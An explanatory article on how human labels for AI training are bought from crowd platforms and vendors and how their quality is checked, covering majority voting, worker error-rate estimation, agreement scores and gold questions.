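# Quality-Control Failures in Crowdsourced and Outsourced AI Data Labeling

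## How are human labels for AI bought and sold, and what can go wrong?

Data labeling means recording human judgments about text, images, sound or program output so that developers can use them to train or test an AI system. A label is one worker's answer about one item. For example, a worker might record that a photograph shows a bicycle, that a review is hostile, or that the first of two chatbot replies is better. AI developers rarely employ the workers themselves. They post the work on a crowd platform, an open marketplace where strangers do it for a small fee, or they buy finished data from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages the workers.

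What developers buy has changed as models have improved. For years they mostly bought category labels for images and text. Chatbots created demand for comparisons between two answers and for example answers that a chatbot could learn to imitate. By 2026 developers were also buying tasks and graders. A task is a problem for an AI system to solve, with its instructions and files. A grader determines whether the system's submission succeeds. It may consist of software tests, a prompt that instructs another model to judge, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights.

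Graders matter because reinforcement learning relies on their scores. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm has no other information about what good work is, so passing wrong submissions (false accepts) trains the model towards wrong work, and failing right ones (false rejects) trains it away from right work.

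Programming suits this method because a computer can check whether code compiles and produces the right output. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an American magazine investigation, AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like in their fields.

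### One batch on Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened the best-known crowd platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. It called customers "requesters" and each small job a "Human Intelligence Task," or HIT.

Suppose a requester had 10,000 street photographs and wanted to know which showed a bicycle. The requester wrote the instructions, designed the page where workers would answer, and set a time limit and a price, typically a few cents. The requester could also reserve the job for "Masters", workers whom Amazon had selected by using statistical models to analyze their record. Under the rules in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a worker chose a HIT from a list and accepted it, which started a timer. If the timer ran out, Amazon offered the HIT to somebody else. A worker who submitted an answer in time got another, similar HIT.

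The requester then had 30 days to approve the answer, which released the payment, or reject it and pay nothing. Amazon took no part in the decision. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester, but a reply was not guaranteed. All submitted work belonged to the requester, and the FAQs make no exception for rejected answers. Each decision also counted towards the worker's approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted, which other requesters used to filter workers.

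To guard against mistakes, a requester could pay for redundancy, giving the same photograph to several workers and combining their answers. At three cents an answer and three workers per photograph, the batch would cost $900 before Amazon's commission. The requester could also mix in gold questions, which were photographs whose right answer was already known. The finished dataset was a list of 10,000 file names with a yes or a no beside each.

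Amazon itself asked workers for identity and tax details, ran an automated verification that typically took a few minutes, and capped the number of HITs a worker could do in a day to defend against bots and scripts.

Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 190 countries, though The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* notes that the figure is not recent. Amazon closed the platform to new customers on 30 July 2026 and announced in August that it would shut it down permanently on 30 September.

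### One batch at a managed vendor

A vendor replaces the open list with a workforce it picks and supervises. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* names Scale AI and Surge AI among the specialised firms that AI laboratories now tend to rely on. Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers and moved into the same business when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data.

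The batch starts with recruitment. 凤凰网 describes how a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. It led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her CV. Some weeks later she received a job offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Mercor then added her to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where several hundred people were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria that defined it. An assignment took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning, and within the week a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

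Large projects split the work further. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who belongs to a Mercor team of 40 that writes instructions for an AI model about fictional cases. One instruction is to write the social history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on the project.

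Careful buyers check the labels throughout the project. For *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that outlines objects in images, the team checked samples from both the vendor's workers and the vendor's own quality team, met the vendor weekly, and answered questions about odd cases in a shared spreadsheet. The team often rewrote the guidelines as new cases came up, and the vendor could then give each worker individual feedback. The vendor also set the hourly wage. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural chatbot answers sound in 47 languages, compared the vendor's labels with experts' labels to find systematic misreadings. The project held two or three question sessions a week with its experts and one with the vendor's workers.

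Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from AI model developers, according to a Mercor financial document described by The Information and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. In June the company's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, so at that share contractors would earn about $3.7 million a day in total. In November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026).

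### Why the buyer knows less than the seller

The buyer receives a file of labels, often just a column of yes and no, that shows little about how they were produced. The worker knows whether she read the whole chatbot answer or only its opening, and whether she was sure of her choice. The vendor knows whom it hired, what it told them and how many labels a second person looked at. Economists call this asymmetric information, and it also occurs in used-car sales and home repairs. The problem is hard to resolve for labels because the only complete check is to have the work done again, which means paying for it twice.

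A small spot check often can't show whether a vendor has delivered the accuracy it promised. Suppose a vendor promises 95 percent accuracy and the buyer redoes 100 labels. If the labels are that accurate, the buyer should find about 5 errors, though the count will usually vary between 1 and 9. If the true accuracy is 90 percent, the count will usually fall between 5 and 16, so finding 7 errors is consistent with either rate. This calculation also assumes that the buyer's own answers are right, which is doubtful wherever the label depends on expert judgment or taste.

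*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty in the car industry, where developers need labeled camera and sensor data to train driving software to recognise its surroundings. The study draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, conducted between October 2024 and April 2025. One interviewee said that reviewing so much data manually is uneconomic, so errors go unnoticed. A quality expert at a labeling firm complained that the market has no common benchmark for comparing providers. Some datasets reach their users with no record of how they were labeled.

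Workers are also uninformed about the purpose of their work. A machine-learning expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data was supposed to train. At Outlier, Scale AI's platform for chatbot training, workers see code names such as Cabbage Patch instead of clients' names and may not discuss their guesses about who the clients are, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

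### Kinds of failure

Bad labels have several causes, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

| Failure | What happens | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A worker who is trying gives a wrong answer, from tiredness, haste or lack of knowledge | Scattered disagreement with other workers; none if they all make the same mistake |
| Unclear instructions | Workers follow guidelines that are vague, contradictory or different from what the buyer meant | Workers split on the same sort of item; none if the vendor teaches everyone one wrong reading |
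| Minimal effort | A worker does just enough to get paid | Short working times, thin comments, mistakes on the hard items |
| Spam | A worker submits work for pay with no real attempt at it | Random or repeated answers; much less if the worker always picks the commonest category |
| False identity or location | The person doing the work is not the one whom the buyer or vendor approved, or is in another country | Little in the labels; sometimes something in login, network or payment records |
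| Collusion | Workers share their answers, or one person answers from several accounts | Unusually high agreement, which looks like quality |
| Undisclosed model use | A worker passes off a language model's output as their own where the rules forbid it | Sometimes a recognisable style in written answers; almost nothing in a single click |

The failures also combine. One person with five accounts can label the same item five times, and a requester who paid for labels from five different people then sees what looks like five workers agreeing.

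Honest error and unclear instructions get less attention than cheating, but Saeeda and colleagues found plenty of both. One interviewee had seen guidelines that were 140 pages long. Others described requirements that passed from the car maker through several firms and reached the workers incomplete or altered. In one case, it was unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. In another, the list of categories came from the United States and did not include trams. Software that proposes labels in advance added more errors, because workers trusted it and accepted its suggestions without checking them properly.

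The researchers sorted the problems interviewees described into 18 types of error, none of which is cheating. The list helps explain where ordinary mistakes come from, but it is weak evidence that cheating is rare, because the interviewees were engineers, researchers and quality managers, with no rank-and-file workers among them, and the study left out any problem that came up three times or fewer.

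### Pay, time limits and unclear standards

Workers' accounts suggest that the terms of the job cause some of these failures. The fullest figures for the United States come from Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers, with 15 longer interviews, by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work to appear, and only 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for such time. Among those who worked to an estimated time per assignment, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87 percent regularly got assignments they weren't adequately trained for. The sample is small and its sponsors campaign for these workers, so the percentages may not carry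 over to the whole workforce.

AlgorithmWatch reached similar findings through more than 50 interviews with workers for Outlier and its competitors. On some Outlier projects, workers who exceeded the allotted time could abandon the assignment or continue at a reduced rate, and they earned nothing if the extra time also ran out. One teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. She fixed one but could not find the other as time ran down towards the zero-pay cutoff. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

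Paying a fixed amount per assignment discourages care. A worker who completes a $15 assignment in an hour earns $15 an hour. If she spends another 30 minutes checking sources, her wage falls to $10 an hour, and the timer may run out before she finishes. She can raise her hourly rate by skimming or by asking a chatbot.

These problems also affect better-paid expert work. A communications specialist whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria joined a project for a leading AI laboratory through a vendor. The client soon sharply cut the time allowed per assignment, and workers who ran over lost their pay. The project's workforce tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three in her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders seldom answered questions about them; some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. A worker in that position has to guess the standard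 and may guess differently from her colleagues.

None of these accounts measures how many labels came out wrong, so the size of the effect is unknown, but they are relevant to how buyers respond. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes managers who often see workers as opponents trying to get paid for low-effort work, and who therefore use surveillance, reject work and withhold pay. Those measures make sense against spam, but they don't help a worker who misread a 140-page guideline get the next label right, and they take away a day's earnings. Penalties also hit people who did nothing wrong. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former worker on the platform and later an organiser there, recalls mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and a security rule that could ban members of one household because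 they shared an internet address.

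## When does asking several workers give a right answer?

A requester who has paid several workers to label the same item can choose a label by majority voting, keeping the answer that most workers gave. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, call this the simplest way to combine answers and note that it is still widely used.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

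Suppose three workers judge whether a street photograph shows a bicycle, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4 percent, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its total chance of being right is 89.6 percent. Five workers raise the figure to 94.2 percent and seven to 96.7 percent, so each extra pair of workers adds less accuracy for the same cost.

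For an odd number of workers n, each right with probability p, the general formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which fewer than half are wrong:

q = Σ C(n, i) × pⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − p)ⁱ, for i from 0 to (n − 1)/2

Here i is the number of wrong answers and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which workers gave them.

| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
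|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The formula assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of which is right. It also assumes that all workers are equally accurate, that their accuracy is the same on every photograph, and that they err independently, so one worker's mistake on a photograph doesn't make the next worker more or less likely to get it wrong. Extra votes help only if workers are right more than half the time. Below that, they make the result worse, as the top row of the table shows.

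When workers differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best worker alone. If three workers are right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, their majority is right 80 percent of the time. The requester would do better to use only the best worker, but it is difficult to find out who that is.

### How many amateurs equal an expert?

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested redundancy on Mechanical Turk with five language tasks that already had expert labels. They bought ten labels per item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82.

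| Task | What workers judged | Result with ten labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | How strongly 100 headlines convey six emotions, and how positive they are | Average correlation with expert ratings of 0.69, against 0.60 for a single expert |
| Word similarity | How alike the words in 30 pairs are | Correlation of 0.952 with published ratings; an earlier study got 0.958 |
| Entailment | Whether one sentence follows from another, for 800 pairs | 89.7% match with expert labels; experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% |
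| Event order | Which of two events came first, for 462 pairs | 94% match |
| Word sense | Which of three meanings "president" has in 177 sentences | 99.4% match |

The single mismatch on "president" was the experts' mistake. They had marked an Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

The study's best-known figure, that four non-expert labels equal one expert label, comes from the emotion task alone. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of several workers and measured how many workers it took for the average to correlate with the expert panel as well as a single expert did. It took four overall, but two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine and ten were not enough for fear. Matching a single expert was also a modest standard, because the experts did not agree closely among themselves. On surprise, one expert's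 ratings correlated at only 0.46 with the average of the others. The four-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to a task such as medical diagnosis, where an expert may know something that amateurs don't, however many are asked.

### Another label or another item?

A developer with a budget for 10,000 training labels can label 10,000 photographs once, or about 3,300 photographs three times each with fewer mistakes. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) examined this choice in *Get Another Label?*, using 12 existing datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated workers who gave the right answer with probability p, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting labels.

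When new items cost nothing, the choice between relabeling old items and labeling new ones depended on how noisy the labels were and how many items the classifier already had. In one mushroom-classification task, the developer had 100 mushrooms and workers were right 60 percent of the time. Relabeling those 100 improved the classifier more than buying labels for new mushrooms. With 50 mushrooms and workers who were right 80 percent of the time, buying labels for new ones helped more, because the labels were already fairly good and the classifier still had much to learn from new examples.

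Items often cost money too, since somebody has to take the photograph or run the medical test. If an item costs three times as much as a label, an item with five labels costs only twice as much as an item with one. At that price, and with workers who were right 60 percent of the time, majority voting over five labels beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage grew as items became more expensive.

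Buying extra labels only where they were needed also helped. Sheng and colleagues first tried the obvious rule, which was to relabel the items with the most evenly split votes. It failed because most of the extra labels went to a few contested items, and none went to items on which the first workers had agreed on a wrong answer. Weak workers often agree on wrong answers: when three who are each right 60 percent of the time agree, they are right only 77 percent of the time. A better rule combined the split with the number of votes and the partly trained classifier's confidence about the item. With workers at 60 percent, this rule gave an average classifier accuracy of 79.5 percent, against 73.7 percent when every item received extra labels in turn.

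### Estimating each worker's errors

Majority voting gives a careful worker and a careless one the same say. Statisticians had a remedy long before Mechanical Turk. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their method works on any set of items that several people have labeled:

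1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and draw up a table of error rates for each worker. The table gives the share of "yes" items that she called yes and the share of "no" items that she called no. Count how common each label is as well.
3. Use the tables to work out, for each item, how probable each label is given who answered what.
4. Put these probabilities in place of the first guesses, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

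Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are each asked to mark which of ten photographs contain a bicycle. Ada and Ben make one mistake each. Cleo misreads the question and marks the photographs without a bicycle, so all her answers are reversed.

| Photographs | Truth | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 to 8 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | no | **no** |
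| 10 | no | yes | no | yes | **yes** |

The majority is wrong on photographs 9 and 10, because Cleo casts the deciding vote whenever Ada and Ben differ.

The first guess is the majority column, which has five yeses and five noes. Ada matched it on all five yeses and four of the noes. Ben matched it on four of the yeses and all five noes. Cleo matched it on only one of each.

On photograph 9, Ada answered yes, and Ben and Cleo answered no. According to the tables, the chance of those three answers is 1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, if the photograph shows a bicycle, and 0.2 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.04, if it doesn't. The two labels are equally common in the first guess, so the probability of a bicycle is 0.16 out of 0.20, or 80 percent. The same calculation for photograph 10 gives an 80 percent probability of no bicycle, so one round has corrected both mistakes. After a second round, Cleo's estimated accuracy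 falls from 20 to 4 percent, and the probability of a bicycle in photograph 9 rises to 96 percent.

Cleo's answers are now useful evidence, because on a yes-or-no question a worker who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. A worker who clicks "no" on nine photographs out of ten, whatever they show, gives the requester no information. Her "no" is equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no, so it cancels out of the calculation. The method therefore defends well against spammers who always pick the most common category, even though their answers are usually correct.

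When workers differ in accuracy, the majority answer can be the less likely one, even if nobody has misread the question. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe a case in which two mediocre workers choose a rare category and a better worker chooses the common one. The rare category wins the vote but has only an 11 percent probability of being correct. They also applied their model to a task in which up to 25 workers per sentence picked the right sense of a word. The model labeled most sentences with high certainty, even for words on which pairs of trained annotators had often disagreed, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators'.

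A requester who already has expert answers for some items can estimate the tables from those and skip the guessing. Snow and colleagues did this and raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the entailment task and 3.4 on event order. In the simplest version, a worker's vote multiplies the odds that her answer is correct by her chance of being right divided by her chance of being wrong. A worker who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 9. Five workers who are each right 60 percent of the time and all agree multiply them by about 7.6, so the one good worker outvotes them.

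These gains are not guaranteed. Many workers label only a few items, which provides little data for an error table. In the entailment task, a large number labeled only 20 sentence pairs each. More votes per item also leave fewer errors for the method to correct. A 2019 study by Li, Rubinstein and Cohn found that many advanced methods did no better than a majority vote on public datasets, which commonly had five or more labels per item.

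Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, checked the assumptions behind such methods on seven real datasets, including Snow and colleagues' entailment and event-order labels. They found strong evidence against the assumption that a worker has one fixed accuracy. When workers judged whether an image contained a certain kind of bird, the typical worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between images with the bird and images without it. The gap between positive and negative sentences from film reviews was under 7 points. Dawid and Skene's tables allow for such gaps by recording a separate rate for each true label. But the tables don't allow for some bird photographs being harder than others. In four of the seven datasets, a model that included each item's difficulty fitted better.

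### Mistakes that workers share

All these calculations assume that workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that three workers copy their answers from one source that is right 80 percent of the time, such as a member of their group chat or a chatbot. Their majority is then right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single answer. But the three agree on every item, and when three independent workers who are each right 80 percent of the time agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time. A requester who assumes independence will therefore expect 15 errors per thousand labels and get 200.

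Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. If two honest workers join, each working alone and right 90 percent of the time, the three copiers still win every vote, so the first guess consists entirely of copied answers. The copiers score 100 percent against that guess. The honest workers score about 74 percent, because they match the copied answer only when they and the source are both right or both wrong. The method then gives the most weight to the three least accurate workers, and further rounds don't change the result. The same thing happens in the bicycle example if Ben misreads the question as Cleo did. The first guess is then mostly backwards, so Ada appears to be the one who misread it. Passonneau and Carpenter accept that the method can't tell right answers from wrong ones when too many workers deliberately answer wrongly, though they saw no sign of such workers in their own data.

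Workers can misread instructions in the same way without talking to each other. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 photographs show a cargo tricycle, which the requester doesn't want counted as a bicycle, but the instructions don't mention tricycles. If every worker counts them as bicycles, the finished labels can't be more than 95 percent accurate, whether the requester pays for three workers or thirty. Adding one sentence to the instructions would fix all 500 labels. Workers can also make the same mistakes because an item is hard. In one project that Passonneau and Carpenter describe, annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

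Requesters often report agreement as a measure of quality, which is risky for this reason. Many use Cohen's kappa, a score that removes the agreement to be expected by luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two workers as (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of items on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Two workers can score a perfect 1 by copying the same answers, or by both being wrong on every item of a yes-or-no task. Good workers can score badly when one label is rare. If 95 percent of photographs contain no bicycle and two independent workers are each right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 82 percent of photographs. Chance alone would produce about 76 percent agreement, so their kappa is 0.25, far below the 0.8 that projects often ask for.

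How often real workers make the same mistakes is harder to establish. Sheng and colleagues generated errors independently in their simulations, but they expected real workers' errors to be correlated. Snow and colleagues pointed out that Mechanical Turk could guarantee ten different accounts but not ten different people. In a 2016 study that Burrell and Schoenebeck cite, Yin and colleagues found an extensive network of crowd workers who told each other about enjoyable or well-paid jobs. Workers could also use these channels to share answers.

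Very high agreement can be a warning. Three independent workers who are each right 80 percent of the time should be unanimous on only 52 percent of items. If three workers are unanimous on nearly all of them, either the items are easier than expected or the answers have a common source, and the requester can't tell which from the votes alone.

### Items without a single right answer

Majority voting also assumes that a right answer exists. That is a reasonable assumption when workers identify bicycles, but less so when they judge whether a comment is hostile or which of two chatbot replies is better.

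Suppose 60 percent of careful readers would call a comment hostile. A majority of five randomly chosen readers will call it hostile about 68 percent of the time, so if the requester repeated the job with new workers, the label would often change. With 101 readers, the majority would call it hostile about 98 percent of the time. The label is now stable, but opinion is still split 60 to 40, and the dataset contains the same "hostile" label as it would for a comment everybody found hostile. A model trained on those labels cannot learn that the two comments differ.

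The result also depends on whom the requester recruits. If younger readers take a phrase as a joke and older readers take it as an insult, the majority label reflects which group supplied more workers. Dawid and Skene's method does not help, because it also assumes that each item has one true label. If the split recurs across many comments, the method estimates high error rates for the smaller group and gives its labels even less weight.

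Experts disagree too. Sheng and colleagues quote a note on medical data in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65 percent of diagnoses. Its writer suggested that the experts might have learned different practices at different hospitals, but also wondered whether their labels were correct at all. These explanations call for different responses, and counting votes can't distinguish them.

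Asking workers for their reasons can help show whether a disagreement is real. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a procedure in which workers answer, justify their answer and then reconsider it, and report that it improved accuracy by 20 percent over a majority vote. Comparing reasons can reveal a careless reading or a gap in the instructions. For example, the interviews by Saeeda and colleagues brought up the car industry's uncertainty over a pedestrian on a scooter, a gap the buyer can close with a rule. If workers still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

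Another way is to look for patterns in who disagrees. Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe a study in which Kairam and Heer had people mark the names of people, places and other entities in Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles. Kairam and Heer grouped workers by their answers and found groups that differed systematically. Two readings of the same instructions could produce such groups, though random carelessness would not, so somebody still has to look at the items on which the groups differ.

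A buyer who wants to keep the disagreement can ask for every worker's answer instead of one label per item. The model can then train on the proportions, so that a comment that splits workers 60–40 counts as partly hostile. Sheng and colleagues tested a version of this by giving the classifier a weighted copy of each item for every different label it had received. The classifier usually did better than with majority labels when workers were right 60 percent of the time, but the advantage disappeared when they were right 80 percent of the time. Every item in that experiment had one true label, so the result is about worker error and is only indirect evidence about differences of opinion. Burrell and Schoenebeck also restricted their tests to items with a true label, and referred readers to work by Basile, Gordon and Plank and their colleagues on how to use labels when no single answer is right.

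## How well do questions with known answers catch bad work?

Unlike comparing workers' answers with each other, gold questions can reveal a mistake that every worker makes. If the requester with the bicycle photographs includes a few cargo tricycles in the gold questions, she will see that workers count them as bicycles and can correct the instructions.

### Making and scoring gold questions

An expert usually labels a small sample of the items, and the requester drops any that careful people might disagree on. The platform then mixes the remaining items, called gold questions, into each worker's queue, where they look like ordinary work, and records the share the worker gets right.

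Some requesters use the scores only after the job is over. They discard weak workers' labels, or weight each worker's vote by their gold score, as Snow and colleagues did. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) cites a film-rating task in which such weighting raised accuracy from 95 to 99.8 percent.

Le and colleagues used gold during the work. Three of the four worked for CrowdFlower, a company that ran labeling jobs through Mechanical Turk and other sources of labor. Workers sorted an online shop's search results into "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" and "Spam", at 20 cents for 25 results. An iPhone case, for example, does not match a search for "iphone". Workers started with 20 gold results and earned nothing unless they passed. After that, they saw five gold results for every 20 ordinary ones. When they got one wrong, the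 page showed the right answer and the reason for it. If their score fell too low, they were warned to reread the instructions, and if it stayed low, they lost access to the task.

Gold questions of this kind train workers who have misunderstood the task and screen out those who are clicking at random. Of the 255 workers who came to the task, 149 did the training and 116 passed it. Le and colleagues expected many workers to skip the instructions and look at them only after a mistake, so workers also learned from the feedback some of what they would normally learn from instructions.

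### How many gold questions are enough?

On a test of ten gold questions with a pass mark of eight, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of passing (34.9 percent for getting all ten right, 38.7 percent for nine and 19.4 percent for eight). A worker who is right 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance. The table gives the chance of passing for longer and shorter tests with the same 80 percent pass mark.

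| Gold questions | Pass mark | Worker right 90% of the time | Right 80% | Right 70% | Guessing (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 74% | 53% | 19% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 68% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 63% | 24% | 1% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 58% | 8% | under 1% |
| 100 | 80 | over 99% | 56% | 2% | under 1% |

A ten-question test stops most people who guess, but it lets through many mediocre workers. Suppose 70 workers who are right 90 percent of the time and 30 who are right 70 percent of the time take a test with a pass mark of eight. On average, 65 of the better workers and 11 of the weaker ones will pass, so the weaker group's share falls only from 30 to 15 percent. Raising the pass mark to nine cuts a weaker worker's chance of passing to 15 percent, but it also fails a quarter of the better workers. A longer test separates the two groups better, though no test length can reliably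 classify a worker whose accuracy is right at the pass mark.

Each extra gold question costs money but adds nothing to the dataset. One for every four ordinary questions would add 7,500 answers and $225 to the $900 bicycle batch, besides the expert's time. Fifty gold questions make sense for a worker who labels 2,500 photographs, but not for one who labels 20 and leaves. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb from earlier research, which is to use the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so ten gold questions for 100 labels. That research concerned estimates of quantities such as prices, so the rule may not suit other work.

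Errors in the gold answers can also make good workers fail. If one of the ten gold answers to a yes-or-no question is wrong, the worker who is right 90 percent of the time passes only 79 percent of the time. She may then lose her pay or her access to the job for giving a correct answer.

The table also assumes that each worker's accuracy is fixed, but people can decide how hard to try. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed a worker who earns a bonus for passing and dislikes both effort and risk. As the test gets longer, her score follows her true accuracy more closely, so she can save effort by aiming just above the pass mark. To get the effort he wants, the buyer has to move the pass mark closer to the accuracy that effort produces, which makes the result depend more on chance. Liu and colleagues proved that under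 the best contract of this kind, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces that quantity by a factor of only about 4.5. If the worker's accuracy were fixed above the pass mark, the variance would shrink exponentially.

### The mix of answers

Gold questions can also teach workers the wrong lesson. In the search task, about 83 percent of the ordinary results were "Not Matching". Anyone who noticed this could be right that often by clicking "Not Matching" every time, without reading anything.

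Le and colleagues ran the task five times with different mixes of gold answers and randomly assigned workers to one of them.

| "Not Matching" share of the gold | Average worker's accuracy | Share of her "Not Matching" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the questions with known answers resembled the real data, but this was partly because they had learned to expect "Not Matching". Majority votes among five workers were most accurate, at 87.7 percent, when 47.3 percent of the known answers were "Not Matching" and about as many were "Matching". When 84 percent were "Not Matching", the majority was right 85 percent of the time. Workers who expect one answer tend to miss the same exceptions, so the majority misses them too.

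A balanced mix of gold questions also catches workers who click the same answer every time. With a pass mark of 80 percent, a worker who always clicks "Not Matching" would pass with 84 percent on gold questions that resemble the data, but fail with 47 percent on the balanced set.

The experiment is weak evidence for any exact mix. Le and colleagues ran each mix once, with between 17 and 37 workers who had passed the training, and the two majority results differ by less than three points. Earlier runs of the task had contained mostly "Matching" results, so returning workers may already have had expectations about the answers.

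### Generating gold automatically

A balanced set of questions with known answers is hard to collect when one answer is rare. If 5 percent of photographs contain a bicycle, an expert has to look through about 1,000 to find 50 that do.

In 2011 Oleson and colleagues, including the three CrowdFlower employees from the search experiment, proposed generating the questions with a program instead. The program takes items with known answers and changes them to introduce a type of error that workers are known to make. In the search task, for instance, a requester who had noticed workers accepting accessories could pair the names of 200 phones with cases made for them. This would give her 200 questions with the answer "Not Matching", and she could write one explanation for all of them. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, this method provides more gold per question without raising costs. A developer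 can test a grader similarly by planting a known fault in a correct submission.

Generated gold covers only the errors the requester has thought of. A worker could do well on 200 phone cases and still misjudge searches for spare parts.

### Why a reused set wears out

Requesters reuse gold questions because they are expensive to make, but the repetition can reveal which questions are gold. Suppose the bicycle batch has 100 gold photographs and collects 7,500 gold answers. Each gold photograph then appears 75 times, while each ordinary one appears three times. A worker who never sees the same photograph twice can't notice this alone, but workers can detect it by comparing the photographs they have seen.

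Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *All That Glitters is Gold* (2018) and *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that a group of workers could automate this comparison with shared software. The software estimated which questions were likely to be gold without needing to know the answers. On data from a commercial crowd platform, the method still worked when the gold was randomised in several ways. It also worked on generated gold, because questions made from one pattern resemble each other.

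The score is misleading when workers can recognize the gold questions. A worker who gets 95 percent of them right and guesses on everything else passes the ten-question test 99 percent of the time, even though about half of her other yes-or-no labels are wrong. In Checco and colleagues' experiment, however, workers spent more time on the questions that the software flagged without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work went up. Workers in an experiment may be more conscientious than people who install such software to cheat, so cheaters might still guess on the unflagged questions.

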